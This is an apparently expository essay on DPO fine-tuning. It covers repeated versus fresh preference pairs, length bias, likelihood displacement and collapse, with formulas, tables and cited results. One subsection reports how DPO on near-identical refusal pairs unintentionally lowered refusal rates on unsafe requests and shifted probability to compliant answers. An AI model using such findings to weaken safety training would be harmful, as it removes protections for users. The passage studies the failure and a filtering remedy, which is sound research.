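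A direct test could use a grid like this one, with a batch size of 64. Each cell gives the number of distinct pairs:

| Updates | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 4,000 | 256,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |

All runs in a row have the same number of updates and differ only in how much they repeat pairs. If scores stay level across a row, repeated pairs are as good as new ones at that length of training. If scores fall from left to right, as repetition increases, new pairs are worth more. The columns show whether the runs overtrain. If quality peaks at about the same number of updates in every column, the later decline probably comes from the amount of training. If it peaks sooner in the columns with more epochs, repetition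 itself is lowering quality.

A developer with 64,000 pairs could choose what to do by comparing three cells: one epoch on those pairs (1,000 updates), two epochs on the same pairs (2,000 updates), and one epoch on 128,000 pairs (also 2,000 updates).

All the pairs should come from the same source, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Every run should start from the same SFT model and complete its own learning-rate schedule, as in the SFT study. Each cell would need several learning rates, because a rate chosen for one epoch may be too high or too low for eight. It would also need several random seeds. A win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between neighbouring cells. Recording the KL divergence would show whether repeated pairs move the model further from the reference model than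 the same number of updates on new ones.

Another set of runs could test pairs made by recombining answers to the same prompt. With 32,000 prompts and 2,000 updates, one model would train on a single pair per prompt four times, and another would train on four different pairs per prompt once each. Both would have the same prompts and the same amount of training, which the Tulu 3 experiment did not guarantee.

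The grid would be fairly cheap to train. DPO on Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight H100 processors, or about $160 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimates. At that rate, training all 16 cells once would cost roughly $1,100, and training them with three learning rates and three seeds would cost about $10,000, excluding evaluation.

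Geng and colleagues also put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings for the Tulu 3 preference data at about $10,000. Another pass over those pairs is therefore some 60 times cheaper than rating as many new ones, and might be worthwhile even if each repeated pair taught the model much less. But new pairs can cost less than that. Geng and colleagues did without GPT-4o's ratings by taking chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a model half that size. Training on these pairs matched the benchmark average from Tulu 3's data (63.4 against 63.0). Developers have less reason to reuse old pairs to save money where this method works, but new pairs remain expensive when only people can judge the answers.

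## Does longer training on the same pairs make answers longer?

When the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer than the rejected ones, a DPO model's answers usually get longer as training continues. In the best-documented run that tracked length over two epochs, answers almost doubled in length during the first epoch, before training repeated any pair. No study has shown that a repeated pair lengthens answers more than a new one would.

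### From four extra tokens to twice the length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found only a slight length bias in two common datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summarisation data. But when they trained Pythia 2.8B on these pairs with DPO, its answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of beta produced longer answers.

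A small example shows how such a slight bias can have such a large effect. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average 80 tokens. Suppose also that people value each additional token at 0.000625 units of reward, so little that an answer 100 tokens longer would win only 51.6% of the time. The exact solution of the RLHF problem adds the reward divided by β to an answer's log-probability before normalising. With β at 0.1, 100 additional tokens add 0.625, which nearly doubles the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's. The best possible model's answers would then average about 160 tokens. With β at 0.5, they would average 89.

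In this example the model doubles its length by roughly halving its chance of stopping at each token. The DPO loss does little to prevent this, because both answers in a pair end once and the lower probability of ending cancels out of the margin. But the implicit reward is a sum over all tokens, and a lower chance of stopping raises the probability of continuing at each token before the end. The longer answer has more of these tokens, so the margin widens if the longer answer is the chosen one.

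Length is also easy to learn because a general tendency to keep writing affects every pair, while a fact about one prompt helps with few others. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, from the first gradient step, training picks up any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers. The DPO gradient may add to this because it gives pairs with higher loss more influence on the updates. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) sampled 1,000 pairs during training and found a higher loss on those whose chosen answer was longer.

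The sum over tokens can't be the whole reason answers get longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) treats dividing that sum by the number of tokens as the direct remedy. A related method, SamPO, samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute the same number of terms to the margin. But when Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with SamPO, its answers averaged 421 tokens, compared with 385 under ordinary DPO. In their data, the longer answer won 73% of the judgements in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. A model can learn this preference for longer answers from the labels, however the loss counts tokens.

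### Length over two epochs

Park and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on the dialogue data for two epochs, with beta at 0.1, and tested checkpoints during training. Within the first tenth of the first epoch, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate had peaked. For the rest of the run, length and KL divergence rose steadily while the win rate did not improve.

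The dialogue dataset has about 170,000 conversations, so a tenth of an epoch is about 130 updates at the paper's batch size of 128. If this run used the paper's usual schedule, the learning rate was still warming up at that point, because the warm-up lasted 150 updates.

Park and colleagues attribute the early peak to GPT-4's preference for longer answers. They argue that the model first learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 scores higher, and never learns the less obvious qualities that people wanted. Length does inflate some of DPO's measured gains. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured DPO's gains for Tulu 2 on AlpacaEval and on a version that matches the length of the competing answers. With lengths matched, the gain fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest.

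But a judge's bias toward longer answers doesn't explain why the win rate stopped rising while the answers kept growing. The advantage of length may level off, or the answers may have been getting worse in other ways that cancelled it out. The run can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one model, dataset and beta.

### A loss that accounts for length

Park and colleagues' remedy begins with a penalty of α for each token in the RLHF objective:

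$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y. This is the original problem with r − α|y| in place of r, so its exact solution has the same form. Solving that for r gives the expression behind ordinary DPO, β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x), with one new term, α|y|.

People still choose between answers according to r, with no penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards, Z(x) cancels as before, but the length terms remain:

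$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr)$$

Here m is the usual margin. If the chosen answer is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, leaving less for the model to learn. With α at 0.01, a new pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27 in the gradient, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

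In the two-epoch comparison, the model trained with this loss hardly lengthened its answers at first, and its win rate improved throughout training. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long. This is good evidence that training on those pairs for two epochs need not cause the early plateau. The paper gives α as 0.1 for this run, ten times the largest value in its other dialogue experiments, so that number is worth checking before repeating the run.

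The penalty had a smaller effect on win rate in the paper's other experiments. At the same beta, it raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the penalty made it possible to use a lower beta without the long answers that usually result. Penalised models with a low beta wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

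A length penalty can be too strong. With α at 0.005, Ferrara and colleagues found that it removed 77% of the added length in their smaller model and 89% in an 8-billion-parameter one, but both models then underrated longer answers. With α at 0.02, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, less than half the SFT model's length. At the exact optimum with beta at 0.1, that penalty would lower an answer's log-probability by 0.2 per token. The collapsed model also used more Markdown formatting than the ordinary DPO model, so penalizing length seems to have increased the model's reliance on another surface feature.

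### Overoptimization without the length bias

Rafailov and colleagues used the same penalty in their 2024 study of overoptimization, and the win rate still peaked and then fell. The penalised models did better once the researchers corrected for length, but worse than ordinary DPO in the runs that stayed closest to the reference model. They suggest that the penalty may even have made overoptimization worse.

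A length penalty can't prevent overfitting because the length term is constant for any given pair. It changes how large the margin between the two answers must be before the pair's gradient weight becomes small. But if the pair's only label favours one answer, the loss still falls as the margin grows without limit. The penalty also doesn't apply to answers that appear in none of the pairs.

To find out which models relied most on length, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log-ratios of each model's own answers on held-out prompts:

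$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma |y| + \varepsilon$$

They then measured how much of the variation the answer's length explained. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move from the reference model, relies on simple features.

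That can be consistent with the finding that a low beta, which loosens the constraint, gives longer answers. The regression measures the share of the variation that length explains, and that share can be high when the total change is small. A tightly constrained model may have learned little except a slight preference for length. Loosening the constraint may strengthen that preference but also change the model in many other ways, so that length explains a smaller share of the variation.

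Park and colleagues ran a similar regression and found that length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on the model's own answers, but almost none on answers in the dataset. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a faulty reward model.

Some of that difference would appear even if the model had no preference for length. On text the trained model writes itself, the expected log-ratio of each token is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token distributions, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to accumulate higher implicit rewards. In the smaller model that Ferrara and colleagues trained with DPO, the log-ratio averaged 0.033 per token, which adds up to about 3 over 100 tokens and 13 over 400. The average can be negative on texts from the dataset, because another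 source wrote them. The regressions are weaker evidence of a learned length bias than the growth in the answers themselves.

### When answers get shorter

DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. In the table below, the first two rows come from Ferrara and colleagues, the third from a smaller experiment by Park and colleagues, and the last two from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026):

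| Starting model | Average length before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 378 | +22% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 252 | 276 | +9% |
| An SFT model | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |
| An instruct model | 580 | 533 | −8% |

Shorter answers do not mean that DPO has failed. Of the two models that wrote shorter answers, the SFT model raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions, from 9.9% to 38.5%, and the instruct model raised its win rate from 37.6% to 54.0%. The length increases in the first two rows are probably underestimates, because Ferrara and colleagues stopped every answer at 512 tokens.

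*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports length increases of 10–40% across its settings, but *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) found opposite trends on two datasets, most clearly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the pairs and on how the starting model writes. The figures in the table come from finished models, so they don't show how quickly length changed during training.

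### Olmo 3's 100-token limit

Recent preference data can have a much larger length bias than the datasets Park and colleagues studied. Ettinger and colleagues found that in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs that took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, it was at least 564 tokens longer. Both ways of making pairs create this bias because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them.

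How much longer chosen answers are than rejected ones depends heavily on the choice of models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, and that the median difference across all pairs was 510 characters. In a preference dataset from Olmo 2, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, and the median difference was 64 characters.

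For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues removed pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. They applied this limit only to ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, because longer answers help with reasoning tasks. The limit made the model's answers much shorter on average but lowered its scores on AIME and MATH, two maths benchmarks on which longer working tends to help. In informal internal tests, people almost always preferred the model with shorter answers.

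After reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the length-controlled model did better than one that started from a DPO checkpoint with higher maths scores but no length control. Its training was also steadier. A developer who chose between the DPO checkpoints by maths score would therefore have picked the worse starting point. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the smaller model benefited because reinforcement learning limited its answers to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can do more within that limit.

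These runs lasted one epoch, so they show that filtering can reduce length, but not whether it would make a second epoch safer. Filtering by length also doesn't remove other shortcuts. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, pairs from Olmo 2 models gave poor results despite having very little length bias. A simple classifier could easily tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones by features such as bold text.

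### Repeated pairs and new pairs

In Park and colleagues' two-epoch run, answer length first doubled while the model was training on new pairs, so answers can grow longer without repetition. The later growth could come from repeating the pairs or from the additional updates. Telling which would have required a second run of the same length on fresh dialogues.

Ferrara and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 32 judgements, slightly more than one pass over their 27,812 training judgements. But four people had judged each pair of answers, so even after ties were removed, each pair appeared about three times per pass, sometimes with conflicting labels. They did not do a comparison run with one judgement per pair, so their results don't show whether this repetition affected answer length.

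In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found no significant gain from training for more epochs on the original pairs. Training on new pairs of answers generated by successive versions of the model raised both its win rate and the length of its answers. The comparison also changed the source of the answers and the reference model, so it can't isolate the effect of repetition.

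Either result is plausible. By the second epoch, a model may have memorised details that separate the two answers in many pairs. Those pairs would then have large margins and small gradient weights, so they would do little to lengthen answers further. With new pairs, the model would have no memorised details to use and would have to rely more on general features such as length, which could make its answers grow faster.

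Some new pairs, however, will have a shorter chosen answer. If the model already favours length too strongly, it will rank many of these pairs wrongly, and their large weights will push it back towards shorter answers. When the same exceptions are repeated, the model can memorise them individually and keep its general preference for length. The previous section's grid of runs with equal numbers of updates could show which effect is stronger if the length of the generated answers were also recorded for each run.

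## Does repetition lower the probability of the preferred answers?

In the most direct experiment so far, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs for four epochs. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. For a smaller model trained on other data, the figure was only 35.57%. Neither model was compared with one trained on fresh pairs, so repetition itself may not be the cause.

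Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this kind of fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The chosen answers become less likely on average even as the DPO loss falls and their margin over the rejected answers grows.

### The same loss from opposite changes

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so very different changes can produce the same loss. With beta at 0.1:

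| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +20 | −20 | 40 | 0.02 |
| −20 | −60 | 40 | 0.02 |
| −200 | −240 | 40 | 0.02 |

Log-probabilities can also fall much further than they can rise. A probability can't exceed 1, so an answer that the model already gives with probability 0.99 can gain only 0.01 in log-probability. If the loss requires a gap of 40, almost all of it has to come from making the rejected answer less likely.

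If the log-probability of a 250-token answer falls by 20, the fall averages 0.08 per token, and each token keeps about 92% of its earlier probability on average. The exact text of the whole answer becomes about 485 million times less likely, but the model would almost never have written those exact 250 tokens anyway, so users notice only the text that it now writes instead.

### Why lowering one answer can lower the other

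One small gradient step on a single pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. The first term is the direct push upwards. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it is harmful when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it is larger than the first term, the chosen answer becomes less likely. The theorem of Kim and colleagues leaves out this side effect.

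In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured gradient overlap on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, and found it positive for 71.4% of pairs. They attribute this to pairs whose two answers say nearly the same thing. In one pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected answer is the same except that it leaves out "the protagonist" and "a".

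After DPO, the average log-probability of chosen answers had also fallen in the test set. The model had never trained on those answers, so at least part of the decline is a general shift in how the model writes. If a new pair first appeared late in training, its chosen answer would probably already be less likely than it was at the start.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues removed most of the usual complications by training on one prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, so every update after the first was a repeat. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

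| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

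The largest fall, in the first row, is harmless because the model's answer is still "yes", only written differently (in lower case, for example, or with a space in front). The fall in the last row is less than a quarter as large, but some of the lost probability went to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues call the first kind of displacement benign and the second catastrophic.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and has a list of the same length, W, for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of its W with h, and the scores determine the probabilities. In their explanation, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which raises the score of every word whose W has a positive inner product with that direction.

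A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can benefit. Suppose that W is a single number for how strongly a word agrees, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, so training pushes h towards agreement. If h rises by 2, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, while "No" loses 2 and "Never" loses 4:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
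| No (chosen) | 80% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Yes (in no pair) | 10% | 87% |

"No" went from 8 times as likely as "Never" to 59 times as likely, and the loss rewards this increase. With beta at 0.1, the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, so another pass over the pair would increase the ratio further.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similar measure of how alike the two answers look to the model, called the CHES score:

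$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors h over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. The formula has the same shape as the gradient expression above with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall. They tested the prediction by training models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking of UltraFeedback by CHES score. The higher the scores in a set, the more its chosen answers fell, without exception in the three models tested. In the sets with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict the falls.

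So whether another epoch lowers the probability of the chosen answers probably depends on which pairs it repeats. Pairs often score high when the rejected answer is longer, because a longer answer contributes more terms to H_l. Data with the usual bias towards long chosen answers may therefore cause less displacement but lengthen the model's answers more.

Larger datasets don't necessarily help either. Razin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding training pairs made displacement worse. They also prove that this can happen, most obviously when an answer chosen for one prompt is rejected for another. New pairs can also lower the probability of the answers chosen in the old pairs.

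### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same researchers then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The starting models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

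On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on the test requests. Training favoured one refusal over another, nearly identical one, and much of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the requests.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Training on up to 15% of the pairs also raised it, but training on more than that lowered it. The pairs with two non-refusals were harmful too, even though they contained no refusal to unlearn. The drop in refusals is the clearest case of practical harm from displacement, and nobody has tested whether another epoch would have made it worse.

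### No penalty on answers outside the data

The geometry explains which answers gain probability early in training. The loss does not prevent these gains because it covers only the answers in the pairs, so many different models can minimise it equally well. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference, both sequences in the pair lost probability under DPO, IPO and SLiC, even though they had first trained the network on the preferred sequence with SFT.

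Pipano and colleagues make this more precise. They prove that exactly the same loss also follows from a KL penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset, instead of every possible answer. Under that penalty, moving probability to other answers costs nothing. If the best answer outside the data has reward r*, which is at least as high as any in the data, and there is enough probability to go round, the solution gives each answer in the data a probability of

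$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r^*}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The exponent is at most −1, so the probability of every answer in the data, chosen or rejected, falls to 37% of its reference value or less. With beta at 0.1, the probability of a chosen answer whose reward is 0.1 below r* falls to 14% of its reference value. The assumption about r* is mild, since a prompt usually has only two answers in the data and a better answer than either nearly always exists.

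The proof doesn't show that training reaches this solution. Minimising the loss is compatible with both this solution and the one DPO was designed to find, and training for another epoch doesn't rule out either.

### Four epochs on the same pairs

Pipano and colleagues' main run used about 92,900 pairs of Reddit summaries, low-rank adapters, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 64. That makes about 1,450 updates per epoch and 5,800 in all. They also trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for four epochs. For both models they compared DPO with a loss of their own, SquaredPO. The table covers only the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch:

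| Share that kept falling | Llama, DPO | Llama, SquaredPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| In epochs 2 and 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
| In epochs 2, 3 and 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

In both DPO runs, nearly every preferred answer whose probability fell in the first epoch became less likely again in the second. The runs diverged in the third epoch, when more than half of the answers that had fallen twice stopped falling in the Qwen run. Those answers may still have been far less likely than at the start, because a single rise counts as stopping. The two runs differ in model, size and dataset, and it isn't clear which of these caused the divergence.

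The percentages include falls of any size. If the linear learning-rate schedule went down to zero, the last epoch had only about 6% of the run's total learning rate, so the falls in that epoch may have been tiny. But in the Llama run, the average chosen answer kept losing probability from epoch to epoch, and it lost much more under DPO than under SquaredPO.

Beta was 0.01, a tenth of Zephyr's. A log-ratio gap of 100 therefore gives a margin of only 1, so a pair's gradient weight shrinks very slowly as the gap grows and is almost as large in later epochs as in the first. With a higher beta, the weight might have shrunk more during the first epoch, leaving later epochs with less effect.

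The quality of the summaries fell too. GPT-4 compared each Llama model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the model before DPO. The win rates, in per cent, include the modified DPO loss of Huang and colleagues:

| Epochs | DPO | Huang and colleagues' method | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

This is strong evidence that four epochs were too many for DPO at these settings, but weaker evidence that repetition was the cause, because four epochs also meant four times as many updates. A control run on 370,000 different pairs might have shown the same decline, especially since chosen answers also lose probability in pairs the model has never seen. To separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates, the researchers would have needed to measure the probability of the same held-out chosen answers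 throughout both runs.

### A loss that resists the fall

SquaredPO replaces log z in the DPO loss with (log z)/z, where z is again the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability. Dividing by z makes little difference while an answer stays near its reference probability. But when a chosen answer falls to a tenth of its reference probability, log z is −2.3 and the new term is −23, so the loss penalises the fall ten times as heavily. Pipano and colleagues describe this as a beta that adapts to each answer, growing as the answer becomes less likely.

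They chose the formula using two conditions. First, replacing the KL penalty with one built from a function f(z) still gives a usable DPO-style loss if the slope of f goes to minus infinity as z approaches 0. Second, in the problem that penalises only the answers in the data, those answers can avoid being pushed below their reference probability only if f is lowest at z = 1 or above. DPO's own penalty, f(z) = z log z, is lowest at 0.37, which gives the 37% above. The lowest point is at 0.57 for Huang and colleagues' method and at 1 for SquaredPO, which uses f(z) = (log z)²/2. Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee that the answers stay above their reference probability, and in the Llama run some chosen answers still became less likely under SquaredPO.

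The new loss is also much easier to reduce, which may explain much of its stability. With beta at 0.01, lowering the rejected answer to a hundredth of its reference probability while leaving the chosen one unchanged reduces the SquaredPO loss to 0.01, but leaves the DPO loss at 0.67. With so little loss left to reduce, SquaredPO soon stops changing the model much. Raising the chosen answer's probability hardly affects the loss, because (log z)/z peaks at 0.37, when the answer is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and then declines.

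The win rates fit this reading. An unchanged model would score 50%, and SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% for all four epochs. It avoided the damage but barely improved the summaries. Pipano and colleagues did not tune its settings, so a better-tuned version might improve them more.

### Why some decline is expected

Developers often prepare for DPO by running SFT on the chosen answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen answers' probability should then fall. If p is the distribution that the chosen answers come from, their average log-ratio is

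$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Perfect SFT on the chosen answers would make the reference model's distribution equal to p, and the first term would be zero. The second term can't be negative, so any change to the model would then lower the average.

Suppose half the chosen answers to a prompt are good and half are excellent. After SFT, the model gives each kind a probability of 50%. DPO then raises the excellent kind to 80% and lowers the good kind to 20%. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. The model has improved, even though the average log-probability of the chosen answers in a training log would have fallen.

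An experiment with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries was consistent with the argument. When the model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers both fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed above zero and showed little trend.

The argument predicts the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't show that any particular fall is safe. Its proponents warn that DPO in this set-up makes all the data less likely "in favor of extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. SFT is also not the only cause of displacement, since Razin and colleagues found it in models that had skipped SFT. Pipano and colleagues started DPO from a general chat model, with no SFT on the chosen summaries. Training could have made those summaries more likely, but it made them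 less likely.

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate, a measure of quality, against the square root of the average fall in the chosen answers' implicit reward on held-out prompts, for the 63 runs described earlier. Win rate rose at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then dropped once the fall passed a certain point. The curve looks much like the one for KL divergence. This is expected because, after SFT on the chosen answers, the fall is approximately a KL divergence averaged over the reference model's answers.

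They conclude that falling likelihood is not necessarily a problem and is even needed for improvement. The first claim is well supported, but the second holds only for this set-up, in which SFT had made some decline almost unavoidable. When Razin and colleagues trained their models on refusal pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people, the chosen answers became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

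### Collapse within a single epoch

In *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026), a model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 74.2% at update 200 to 0.0% at update 1,139. The run lasted one epoch, so repeated pairs did not contribute to the drop.

It didn't use ordinary DPO either. Leng and colleagues gave each prompt a group of eight good answers and eight bad ones, and compared several losses that use the whole group. The run that reached zero used one they call Margin, which applies the DPO loss to the difference between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad answers. All the runs below started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, which scored 69.4%, and used a length-normalised beta of 2. The last column comes from runs whose loss also had a likelihood term, which rewards the model directly for making good answers more likely:

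| Loss | Without the term, earlier checkpoint | Without the term, update 1,139 | With the term, update 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 81.2 (update 1,100) | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Margin | 74.2 (update 200) | 0.0 | 85.8 |
| MPO | 78.0 (update 300) | 0.4 | 87.4 |
| All-Pairs | 79.0 (update 300) | 10.2 | 89.2 |
| Softmax | 79.6 (update 300) | 7.8 | 86.0 |

All four group losses collapsed without the term, but ordinary DPO did not. The Margin model also scored 0.0% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right, so it had apparently stopped giving usable answers. In every group run without the term, the implicit reward of the good answers dropped sharply. Adding the term largely prevented both the drop and the collapse.

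All-Pairs is the most informative comparison because it averages the ordinary DPO loss over all 64 good–bad pairs in a group. Leng and colleagues show that its gradient is, on average, the same as that of ordinary DPO on one randomly chosen pair, but less noisy. Yet All-Pairs ended at 10.2% and ordinary DPO at 80.0%. Each prompt in the All-Pairs run had eight times as many distinct answers, so more varied data did not prevent the poor result. The less noisy gradient may have moved the model further in the same direction, though the paper doesn't test this.

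Ordinary DPO can also lower accuracy without the term. After one epoch, the MATH500 score of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 35.6% to 26.0%. With the term, it rose to 40.8%.

Beta was very low in all of these runs. For a 250-token answer, it was equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.008, close to the 0.01 that Pipano and colleagues used. The two worst declines, one over four epochs and the other within a single epoch, therefore both happened when beta only weakly restrained the model.

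### Harmless decline and harmful decline

Harm does not begin at a fixed drop in log-probability. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" could fall from 0.99 to 0.03 without changing the meaning of the answer, while a much smaller fall in "No" shifted Gemma-2B towards the opposite answer. An answer's total log-probability also depends on its length, so a fall of 20 may be trivial for an essay but severe for a one-line reply.

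A decline in the probability of the preferred answers is least worrying when the reference model has just had SFT on those answers, the fall per token is small, and the quality of generated answers is steady or rising. The early part of the curve that Rafailov and colleagues measured fits this description. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often benign in general chat training, given how often DPO has improved chat models.

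A drop in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when a few words decide the whole answer, as they do when a model refuses or complies. A small shift at the first word can then reverse the meaning, and an average over hundreds of tokens would hide that shift. Near-identical pairs make such a reversal more likely, and can cause one even without SFT or a second epoch.

Collapse differs from an ordinary decline in probability because the quality of the answers also falls, which a developer can only see by generating answers. In Pipano and colleagues' Llama run, the training loss and the chosen answers' probability followed the same trends in the first epoch as in the later ones. But after one epoch the summaries were about as good as before DPO, and after four they lost nearly two thirds of comparisons with the original model's.

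## How can a fixed set of pairs be used without overtraining?

Developers of current open models mostly train for one epoch and use other settings to control how far the model moves from its starting point. The only reason Ettinger and colleagues give for training Olmo 3 for one epoch is that earlier work did the same. They tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs instead, because different benchmarks peaked at different dataset sizes.

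### How open recipes set the amount of training

Ettinger and colleagues trained models at several learning rates and dataset sizes, scored them on development benchmarks, and read answers from the best candidates in what they call "vibe tests". For the Instruct models, they also tried several limits on how much the two answers in a pair could differ in length. They kept the best checkpoint for each limit and chose among those by reading answers and weighing benchmark scores against length.

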